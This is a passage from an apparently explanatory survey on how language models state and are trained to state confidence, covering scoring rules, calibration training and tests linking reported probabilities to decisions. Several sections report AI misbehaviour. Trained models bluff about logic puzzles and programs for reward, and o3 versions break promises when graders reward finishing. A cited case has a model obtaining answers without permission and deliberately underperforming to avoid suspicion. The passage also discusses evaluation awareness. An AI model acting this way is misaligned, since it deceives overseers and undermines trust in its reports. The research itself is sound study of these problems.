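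The comparison favours the outside threshold, because the questions used for the conversion came from the same collections as the test questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program let through 29% of the answers and did worse than abstaining on every question. The probability of "True" that corresponded to a 75% chance of being right on TriviaQA's quiz questions presumably corresponded to a lower chance on PopQA's obscure subjects. A conversion fitted on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA. It still did better than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but not clearly better at 0.75. With no conversion, the program scored 0.65 at a threshold of 0.75, where abstaining on every question scores 0.75.

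The conversion also needs enough questions with known answers. For the released OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, a conversion fitted on 100 questions did worse than abstaining on every question, and one fitted on 200 did better. At a threshold of 0.9, the conversion still did slightly worse than abstaining, even with all 2,540 available questions. One wrong answer at that threshold cancels nine right ones, so the conversion has to be most accurate at the top of the scale, where it has the fewest answers to fit.

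## Training a language model to state its confidence

Moon's small models hardly responded to a scoring rule in the prompt, but other scoring rules had already shaped their replies during training. Many language models go through *reinforcement learning* late in training. The model writes several replies to a question, a program or another model scores them, and the model is updated to make replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Someone who later asks the model for a probability usually doesn't know what earned a high score.

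The respondent in the earlier examples worked out which report would score best and gave it. A model may do that too, but training doesn't require it. If replies with "95% sure" usually scored well during training, the model can learn to write "95%" without representing the rule used to score them. It may keep writing "95%" when a new examiner announces a different rule.

Some training seems to reward high stated confidence directly. In preference training, a second model that has learned which replies people like often scores the replies. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that these scoring models rate replies higher when they express high confidence. This resembles the approval bonus discussed earlier, except that no developer chose its size.

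Someone who knows how a model is rewarded can't always predict what it will learn to do. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. The model earned a fixed amount for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a proof. It could earn more for saying that the conclusion doesn't follow, but only if it also listed everything that does follow and a program accepted the list. The model could therefore be sure of the fixed amount even when it falsely claimed that the conclusion followed.

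At the start, the program accepted 77% of the model's lists, and in one set of four runs an honest denial earned 5% less reward on average than bluffing. A respondent maximizing expected reward would have bluffed every time. In all four runs the model became less honest at first, but its lists also improved, which made honesty more rewarding. It ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. In four control runs, honest denials earned random rewards whose average stayed at the first four runs' starting value, however good the list was, and the model ended up bluffing at least 80% of the time.

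Before the training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple formula that predicted from the model's internal activity whether a conclusion followed. In some runs that ended in bluffing, they found that the formula still worked after the model had stopped giving honest verdicts, so the internal activity still contained at least some of the information needed for a true report.

### Three rewards for an answer and a confidence

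Suppose a developer trains a model to give an answer and its confidence in that answer. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and q the confidence the model states. Scores are rewards in this section, so higher is better.

If the developer rewards only correctness, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is p, the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence q the model states. Training then favours the answer most likely to be right and leaves q unconstrained.

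If the developer rewards only the stated confidence q, using the negative Brier score, the model does best by setting q equal to p, its probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. The model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns exactly 0. It can do this because it writes its own answer and so chooses the event it will be scored on, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose the weather.

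The third possibility is to add the two rewards, so that the model earns a point for being right and loses the Brier penalty:

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

= p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is again q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and extend it to other proper rules with bounded scores. The weights matter, as the table shows.

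| Reward | Answer 60% likely to be right, q = 0.6 | Answer 30% likely to be right, q = 0.3 | Deliberately wrong answer, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | −0.07 | −0.31 | 0 |

With twice the Brier penalty, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic penalty, the chance must be above about 65%.

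The earlier account of proper rules as mixtures of decisions explains why the equal combination works. Suppose there are many users, each of whom sees the model's answer only if q is above a personal threshold t. Under the Brier score alone, the model loses 1 − t whenever a user misses a right answer, and it can avoid that loss by giving a wrong answer instead. Adding a point for correctness removes this incentive, because the model now gains 1 − t for each user who sees a right answer, loses t for each user who sees a wrong one, and gets nothing when the answer is hidden. If every threshold has a weight of 2, these amounts add up to 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the combined reward.

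Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that every smooth reward that favours both effort and honest confidence is a mixture of this kind, apart from fixed amounts that never favour a wrong answer. They also trained small models to test whether a bad reward does damage in practice. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 solved 95% of the easy problems in one mathematics collection after training on correctness alone, 0.03% after training on the Brier score alone, and 95% after training on correctness minus the Brier score.

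The doubled penalty had less predictable effects. Tan and colleagues tested it on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, with some of the sources removed. Accuracy was 53% on the easy questions, 23% on the medium ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63%, 43% and 21% after training on correctness alone. The model apparently stopped trying to answer the questions it was least likely to get right, and some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. It lost almost no accuracy on the first mathematics collection, but it almost never gave a right answer on a second.

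Tan and colleagues also compared several rewards that all favour honest confidence but differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The trained models generally stated higher confidence, relative to their accuracy, when the reward penalised overconfidence less. The one exception was a model that produced many badly formatted replies. Honest confidence is the best report under any proper scoring rule, but a model that hasn't fully learned to give it can still overstate or understate its confidence, depending on the rule.

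### Rewarding the self-report separately

A developer can also remove the incentive to answer wrongly by scoring the confidence on its own. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA. The model answered first, then received the question and its own answer in a separate step and gave a confidence from 0 to 10. Only this second step earned a reward, a capped logarithmic score. The answer was already fixed by then, so the model could not raise its reward by giving a worse one.

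Accuracy stayed at 63%, whereas it had collapsed when Tan and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train answers and confidence together. The two steps use the same model, so training one could in principle affect the other. But in four more models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained this way, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points.

The same separation could work for other self-reports. After a model finishes a task, a developer could ask it whether it broke any instructions and reward that reply only for being accurate. This accuracy is harder to check than that of a trivia answer, which can be compared with an answer key, because a grader who finds no broken instruction hasn't proved that there was none. If the developer rewards "I followed every instruction" whenever the grader finds no violation, the model will also be rewarded for false claims that the grader fails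 to catch.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied this structure with computer programs, where a test can prove that a program is faulty but not that it is correct. Their model received a fixed reward for calling a program correct, and could receive a larger one for calling it faulty and supplying an input on which it failed. Raising the second reward keeps the model from bluffing that a faulty program is correct, but raising it too far leads the model to call correct programs faulty. When an honest report of a fault was worth three times as much on average as the bluff, two models called about half of the correct programs faulty. A developer who rewards admissions of wrongdoing too heavily may likewise get false ones.

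### How far the gains carry over

The usual test of these methods is *calibration error*. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence (often ten), measures the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. The table gives the error in percentage points before and after training, first on the kind of question used in training and then on other kinds.

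| Method and model | Same kind, before | Same kind, after | Other kinds, before | Other kinds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | 53 | 3 | 40 | 21 |
| Correctness minus Brier, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics | 39 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Separate logarithmic reward, Llama 3 8B, trained on TriviaQA | 35 | 2 | 45 (medicine), 28 (common sense) | 11 (medicine), 29 (common sense) |
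| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on HotpotQA | 48 | 4 | 23 | 13 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | 63 | 42 | 31 | 25 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B, trained on HotpotQA | 68 | 10 | 38 | 21 |

The first two rows come from Damani and colleagues, who call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them so that the model would often lack information it needed. It answered 62% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63% for a model trained on correctness alone.

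The correctness-only model had a calibration error of 37 points and a Brier score of 0.37. A model that is wrong 37% of the time and states 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. On six other sets of questions, the correctness-only model's error was 46 points, worse than before this training. The calibration reward cut that error by more than half, but Damani and colleagues describe the remaining error on new subjects as often high. When their model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidence in them could add up to more than 100%.

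The calibration reward reduced error more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA error only from 37 points to 34. Telling the model with the calibration reward to skip that analysis raised its error from 3 points to 9. A second model, trained only to judge whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, did almost as well as the model with the calibration reward, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 elsewhere. A developer who only needs a usable confidence number can therefore get it from a separate model.

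*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to state its confidence without reinforcement learning. Before a model writes a confidence, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. The method computes the Brier penalty for each number, averages the penalties using those probabilities, and adjusts the model to lower the average. The average is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the chance of being right. When models trained on percentages were asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead, they separated right answers from wrong ones better than the competing methods did, so what they had learned wasn't tied to writing percentages. But the gains depended heavily on the model, and Qwen's error on school arithmetic stayed at 13 points.

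A model can also learn which of its answers are more reliable without learning how reliable they are. On common-sense questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training left the calibration error about the same, but it raised the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one from 54% to 64% (counting ties as half). An evaluator who knew some of the correct answers could use them to rescale the model's reported confidence, but someone who took the reports at face value would be misled about as much as before.

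Moon tried to train a model to decide whether to answer, instead of training it to state its confidence as a number. The released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was trained on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, some with a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. For those, the target was to answer if the model's rescaled probability of "True" was above the threshold and to abstain otherwise. If the model had learned to compare its confidence with the threshold, it should have answered more often at lower thresholds. It answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%. At 75%, it answered 1%. Neither 30% nor 75% had appeared in training.

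Only 3% of the training questions had called for an answer at a threshold of 90%, so the model may have learned little beyond abstaining when the threshold is high. Moon trained another version on four thresholds, and it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds it hadn't seen. It also scored better than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, though not at 75%. This was a single run with more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason for the improvement. Both versions lost much of their caution when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added before the question, answering about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

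Moon also checked whether the model had learned anything about its own knowledge. A copy trained on targets from a different model was about as good at choosing which questions to answer, which suggests that OLMo 3 had mainly learned which questions are hard for models in general. When Moon trained the stated confidence directly, two of three runs ended with the model stating 29% for about 99% of its answers. Its average confidence was closer to its accuracy than before, but readers could no longer use the number to judge whether a particular answer was likely to be correct.

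Results were better with Qwen2.5-7B. After training on the same two thresholds, it scored higher at the unseen 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining. Training it on its own targets worked better than training it on another model's. Its stated confidence also varied from answer to answer. Moon ran each trial only once, so the results show that such training can work but not how reliably.

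### How well recent models are calibrated

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Outsiders can't see how companies train their larger models, but they can score the models' answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions were divided equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

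Someone who picks one of the four options at random and states 25% confidence would average a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

These scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, was right on 82.7% of the questions and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. It scored better than that, so its stated confidence helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that it was not the best calibrated model, but the two leading scores are the same to three decimal places. The weaker models' results are better evidence that a more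 accurate model can be worse calibrated, because some of them were more accurate than a random guesser and still scored worse.

Flash-Lite was very overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the book questions, and most of its reports were either close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The better models tended to state 25% on the facts they were unlikely to know, although they guessed right more often than that.

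Some of the reports didn't express confidence at all, because several models refused to quote from books, mostly on copyright grounds, and the examiners scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. The test used only 200 questions, and Anthropic and Google have since announced newer models. Calibration also varies a lot with the questions, as Wang and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash showed.

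### What a model infers about its grader

Some models adjust their behaviour to what they expect a grader to reward. A model's beliefs about its grader could therefore affect the confidence it states, unless stating confidence is only a habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for such adjustment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

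The copy of a late version that had learned that graders reward finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that graders reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In coding tasks, too, beliefs about the grader tended to affect the results more as training went on, while the effect of beliefs about what users or developers wanted stayed about the same.

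Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preference in documents because a model may take a preference stated in the prompt as a sign that it is being tested, and respond to the test instead. They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos that is closer to deliberately adjusting a reported number. A model obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

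Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's written remarks about being tested had little effect on its benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions.

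These experiments measured refusals, promises and other actions, not stated probabilities. It isn't clear whether anyone has directly tested how a belief about the grader affects stated confidence. To test this, a researcher could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by training one copy of a model on documents that describe graders as using the Brier score, and another on documents that describe them as using the linear rule, which rewards extreme reports. Both copies would then state their confidence in the same fixed answers, with no rule in the prompt. If the first copy gave 70% where the second gave 100%, the model would be fitting its reports to the grader described in its training documents. If both gave 90%, the report would look more like a habit, and the researcher could correct it using the model's past record on similar questions.

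## Testing whether a reported probability guides decisions

A model that states 90% confidence out of habit may act as if it were 90% sure, or as if it were only 50% sure. Its past record shows how often such claims turn out true, but not whether the stated number is connected to what the model does next. To test that, a researcher has to compare the report with the model's choices. Whether this comparison is fair depends on what a credence is, which the working definition at the start left open.

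### What a credence is

In 1926, Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person will act on it. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads thinks the left road probably leads to town, and sees a farmer across a field who knows the way. The surer he is, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask. If the wrong road would delay him by an hour and he would walk for at most 18 minutes to ask, his degree of belief in the left road is 1 − 18/60, or 0.7.

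De Finetti instead defined a person's probability of rain as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* attributes this kind of account to both men. On the strictest version, a respondent who reports 0.8 but values the ticket at 65 cents has a credence of 0.65, and her report is wrong.

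Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that credences can't be betting prices. Some people refuse all bets on principle, and others enjoy gambling enough to pay too much. A Zen monk who is indifferent to every outcome would have no betting prices, but he could still think rain more likely than not. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that degree of belief is a basic concept, which bets can help measure but don't define.

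Offering someone a bet can also change the belief it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that whether someone accepts a bet depends on the credence she would have after being offered it. If a stranger offers her generous odds on rain, she may suspect that he has seen a forecast. The bet can also affect the event. Someone might give herself a 50% chance of finishing a marathon, but a 70% chance if she had money on it. She would then pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she finishes, although her credence that she will finish is 0.5.

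A more flexible account treats credences as part of whatever best explains a person's choices overall. Someone who never gambles can still have a credence of 0.7 in rain, because that credence, together with her dislike of gambling, explains why she packs an umbrella and moves the picnic indoors. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. But more than one combination of beliefs and desires can fit the same actions. A person who won't pay more than 65 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains may have a credence of 0.65, or she may have a credence of 0.8 and dislike losing money.

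Other philosophers start from accuracy instead of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces the modern discussion of how to measure a credence's inaccuracy to James Joyce's 1998 work. Joyce argued that credences should obey the laws of probability because any that don't are further from the truth than they need to be. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Her squared errors add up to 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, they would add up to 0.32 and 0.72, so she would be more accurate whether or not it rained.

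Allan Gibbard doubted in 2008 that a concern for truth alone could justify using a proper measure of error. Someone who only wants high credences in truths and low ones in falsehoods could measure her error by the distance between each credence and the truth value (1 or 0), which isn't a proper measure. He thought the case for a proper one comes from using credences to guide action, since proper rules are mixtures of the losses from decisions.

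These accounts disagree about whether choices define a credence or only provide evidence of it. A test requires only the weaker assumption that a respondent's credence normally affects her choices. The disagreement matters more for language models because it is less obvious that they have credences to measure.

### Whether a language model has credences

In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether a pattern in a language model's internal activity counts as a belief. The pattern should be generally *accurate* about matters the model could have learned; *coherent*, so that it doesn't mark both a claim and its denial as true; and *uniform*, so that it works for both geography and medicine. The model must also *use* the pattern to produce its replies. A formula that tells true statements from false ones by reading a model's activity could meet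 the first three criteria even if the model never used the pattern itself.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test models' behaviour against the criterion of use. They also check one form of coherence in the reported probabilities. If a model gives probabilities of heart disease for a patient over 50 and for one under 50, and a probability that the patient is over 50, the weighted average of the first two should equal the probability it gives when it doesn't know the patient's age. In checks of this kind, the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical model fitted to the true frequencies. Models that did well on the tests of behaviour did not necessarily do well on the coherence checks.

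In 2024, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street examined what researchers mean when they attribute a credence to a model. They think such claims are literal descriptions that can be true or false, and that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven. Researchers measure credences by asking the model for a number, counting how often it repeats an answer, or reading the probabilities it assigns to the words of its reply. Even if models have credences, these methods may not track them, so most published figures could be wrong.

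These methods can give quite different results. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between models' stated confidence and the probability they assigned to their chosen answers. A sceptic could also argue that a model trained on human writing may write "70%" simply because a person would have written it there.

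Smolin and Wilder tested whether models' stated probabilities fit their decisions. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. They then assumed that a single hidden number for each case lay behind all 16 answers, and used some of the answers to predict the others.

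For highly capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, but they were much worse for weaker models. For the best models, using just one stated probability gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that using all the other answers gave. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the number is a belief. A model that imitated a consistent person would presumably get similar results.

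It is also unclear whether the number would reflect a belief the model holds in general or only the reasoning it had just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So if a researcher asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, the two can conflict because the model reasoned differently, even if it tried to report honestly both times. Asking each question several times reduces the problem.

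### Whether the action adds information

The first test by Yamin and colleagues is for *sufficiency*. If a report expresses everything the respondent knows about an event, someone who already has the report should not be able to predict the event any better by learning what she did. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher collects cases with outcomes that he knows and the respondent doesn't, such as old patient records.
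2. He asks her for the probability that each patient has a certain illness.
3. Separately, he shows her the same records and asks for a decision, such as whether to diagnose the illness.
4. He takes the patients for whom she gave the same probability, and compares those she diagnosed with those she didn't.

Suppose she reported a 30% chance of illness for each of 200 patients. She diagnosed 80 of them, of whom 36 were ill, and cleared 120, of whom 24 were ill. Since 60 of the 200 were ill, her reports for this group were perfectly calibrated. But 45% of the patients she diagnosed were ill, compared with 20% of those she cleared, so her decisions drew on information that she left out of her reports.

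A doctor who fails this test may still be honest. She may have believed 0.26 for some patients and 0.34 for others, reported both as 0.3, and diagnosed only the second group. She would also fail if she diagnosed children more readily than adults because a missed illness harms them more, but underestimated how often children are ill. Yamin and colleagues rule out this second case by assuming that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill, though they allow any preference between missing an illness and diagnosing a healthy patient. Without some such assumption, a researcher could explain any set of decisions by preferences alone.

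Language models suit this test better than people do, because a researcher can ask for the decision in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the reported probability. When a person has just said "30%", saying it may change what she chooses.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at both minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two tasks used real records, one of heart disease and one of diabetes. The other two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. They ran each one on 200 cases per task, five times per case, with the options to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

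In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action contained information about the outcome that the report lacked. Recalibrating the reports did not fix this. Yamin and colleagues then trained one program to predict the outcome from the report alone, and another to predict it from the report and the action. Adding the action clearly reduced the error in 8 of the 16 combinations. The reduction was largest for Llama on diabetes, at about 30%, and averaged 5% to 6% for the two GPT-5 settings. So someone who wanted to know what GPT-5 thought about a patient would usually lose little by relying on its stated probability, but with Llama it would be worth asking for a diagnosis as well.

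### Whether choices follow the reports

A respondent who picked both her probabilities and her decisions at random would pass the sufficiency test, since neither would depend on the patient. The second test is for *monotonicity*, which means that as her reported probability of the event rises, her choices should shift steadily towards the actions that are worth more if the event happens.

With two actions, the researcher sorts the cases by report, divides them into groups of equal size, and checks that the share of patients she diagnosed never falls from one group to the next. A third option complicates this, because deferring may be most common in the middle. Suppose the results are:

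| Average report | Rules illness out | Defers | Diagnoses illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% | 70% |

Her choices look sensible, even though deferrals rise and then fall. To test them, the researcher gives "rules out" a value of 0 and "diagnoses" a value of 1, then looks for a value for "defers" that makes the average rise at every step. A value of 0.5 gives averages of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.825, so she passes. Yamin and colleagues search for the values that make the smallest increase as large as possible. In this example, deferral gets a value of about 0.67, and each increase is about 0.37. If the average still falls at some step under the best values, no preferences of the kind they consider can reconcile her reports with her choices.

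With five groups of reports, the smallest step was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others it could have been zero, and for Llama on fever it was slightly negative. No model gave a clearly positive result on diabetes.

| Model | Average reduction in error from adding the action | Tasks with a clear reduction | Tasks with clearly rising choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
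| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The two tests can disagree sharply. On the crying task, Llama's smallest step was the largest of any model on any task, but its actions also contained the most information missing from its reports. Its decisions changed in the right direction with its stated probabilities, but those probabilities left out much of the information it used to decide.

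Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. In three of the four model settings, this changed the reports about as much as repeating the ordinary question did. Llama's reports changed considerably more. We would expect stable reports from a model that was already giving its honest probability, but a model with a fixed habit of writing certain numbers would also produce them.

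### Where the choices switch

A respondent who always reported half her credence could pass both tests, because her reports would contain all the information in her credences and rank the cases in the same order. Only the numbers would be wrong, and to check them the researcher has to offer decisions with known stakes.

Suppose the respondent faces nine decisions about whether to act on the possibility of rain. In each, the penalty for a false alarm and the penalty for being caught unprepared add up to 10. The false-alarm penalty is 1 in the first decision, 2 in the second and so on, so the thresholds for acting run from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A respondent with a credence of 0.8 should act at every threshold up to 0.7.

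She reports 0.8, but acts only at thresholds up to 0.6. The researcher puts her *switch point* at 0.65, midway between the highest threshold at which she acts (0.6) and the lowest at which she refuses (0.7). At the 0.7 threshold, a false alarm carries a loss of 7 and being caught unprepared a loss of 3. If she really believed 0.8, her expected loss would be 1.4 from acting and 2.4 from not acting, so she has refused to act when acting looks clearly better.

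One explanation is that she believes 0.65 and has exaggerated, as she would if she thought she was equally likely to be graded by the Brier rule or the linear rule. The researcher can check this by telling her that the Brier rule will be used and asking again.

Another possibility is that she believes 0.8 but minds a false alarm about 2.2 times as much as the stated cost implies. He can check this by offering the same nine decisions about dry weather. If she believes 0.65 and follows the stated costs, her switch point for dry weather will be 0.35. If she believes 0.8 and is just as reluctant to act wrongly on a dry forecast, it will be about 0.1. This check won't help if money is worth less to her on wet days, because that moves both switch points exactly as a lower credence in rain would. Tsakas designed the choice between two coin tosses for that problem.

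She may also have trouble working out which action is better. To find out, the researcher can tell her that the chance of rain is 80% and offer the nine decisions again. If she still switches at 0.6, her original switch point was poor evidence of her credence.

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on recent models. Each model saw a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by a new case. In one conversation, it read the squared-error scoring rule and a statement that honesty would earn the best expected score, then gave the probability of a positive outcome. In nine others, it decided whether to label the case positive under different costs.

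A switch point exists only if the model acts at every threshold up to some level and at none above it. The table shows how often this happened.

| Model | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
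| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85% | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 94% | 88% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71% | 59% | 45% | 45% |

Where there was a single switch point, it was close to the reported probability for the first three models and further away for Llama and Qwen. Sun and colleagues left cases without a single switch point out of the comparison, which makes the weaker models look better. With five features, more than half of Qwen's cases had no switch point to compare with its report.

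Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probability without the table and asked only for the decision. With medium reasoning, it always chose the action that the probability implied. When it had decided from the data, separately from reporting a probability, its choices had matched its reports in 98.4% of cases. Since it could apply the costs, the few mismatches probably arose because it had acted on slightly different probabilities from those it reported. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action about 88% of the time even with the probability supplied. It seems to have had trouble applying the costs, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it didn't fully accept the probability it was given.

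The wording of a decision can also move the switch point. Smolin and Wilder described the same stakes to each model as a probability threshold, as costs for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which they show switch points, switched close to the right probability under all three descriptions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, which need not be a mistake. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that some models make similar risky choices when they hold similar beliefs, while others do so less consistently. A researcher could correct a switch point for a stable attitude to risk, but not for one that changes with the task.

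In less controlled settings, models' actions can clearly differ from their reports. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) finds that a model's stated belief and chosen action can disagree in games with hidden information. It also cites work in which models' actions often contradicted their stated confidence when they bet on prediction markets, used software tools or were challenged by a user.

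### Training reports and decisions separately

If a single credence determined both the report and the decision, training a model to improve one should also improve the other. Sun and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one task, the model read a description of the weather around Denver, gave a probability of significant hail, and decided whether to issue a warning. The true probabilities came from an expert-built forecasting model. A loss of 100 represents the worst possible decision.

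After training on decisions alone, the model's average loss fell by 18 points, but the loss it would have incurred by acting on its reported probabilities fell by only 2. After training on reports alone, that hypothetical loss fell by about 12 points, but the loss from the model's actual decisions fell by only 2, because the model did not consistently act on the better probabilities.

When the model first stated a probability and then made the decision in the same conversation, training on reports helped much more, and the loss from its decisions fell by 11 points. A developer who wants the stated probability to guide the decision may therefore do better to ask for it first. But in the same hail task, training Llama 3.1 8B on reports made its decisions slightly worse even when it could see its report.

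Asking for the probability before the decision is a weaker test. If the model reports "80%" and then acts on that number, the agreement shows that it can follow a number in the conversation, but not that the number matches whatever would have guided the decision if nobody had asked.

### Whether confidence causes abstention

A model's stated confidence could predict its decisions without influencing them, if both depended on something else, such as how familiar the question looked. Kumaran and colleagues tested this for abstention by changing a model's internal activity and observing whether it abstained.

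Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first had each model answer without being able to abstain. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, which they rescaled to match the model's accuracy, and then asked the model how confident it was. They later presented the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

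GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. The earlier probability of its answer was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after they controlled for the answer probabilities. Stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It may therefore help predict what a model will do even when it isn't the best guide to whether the model is right.

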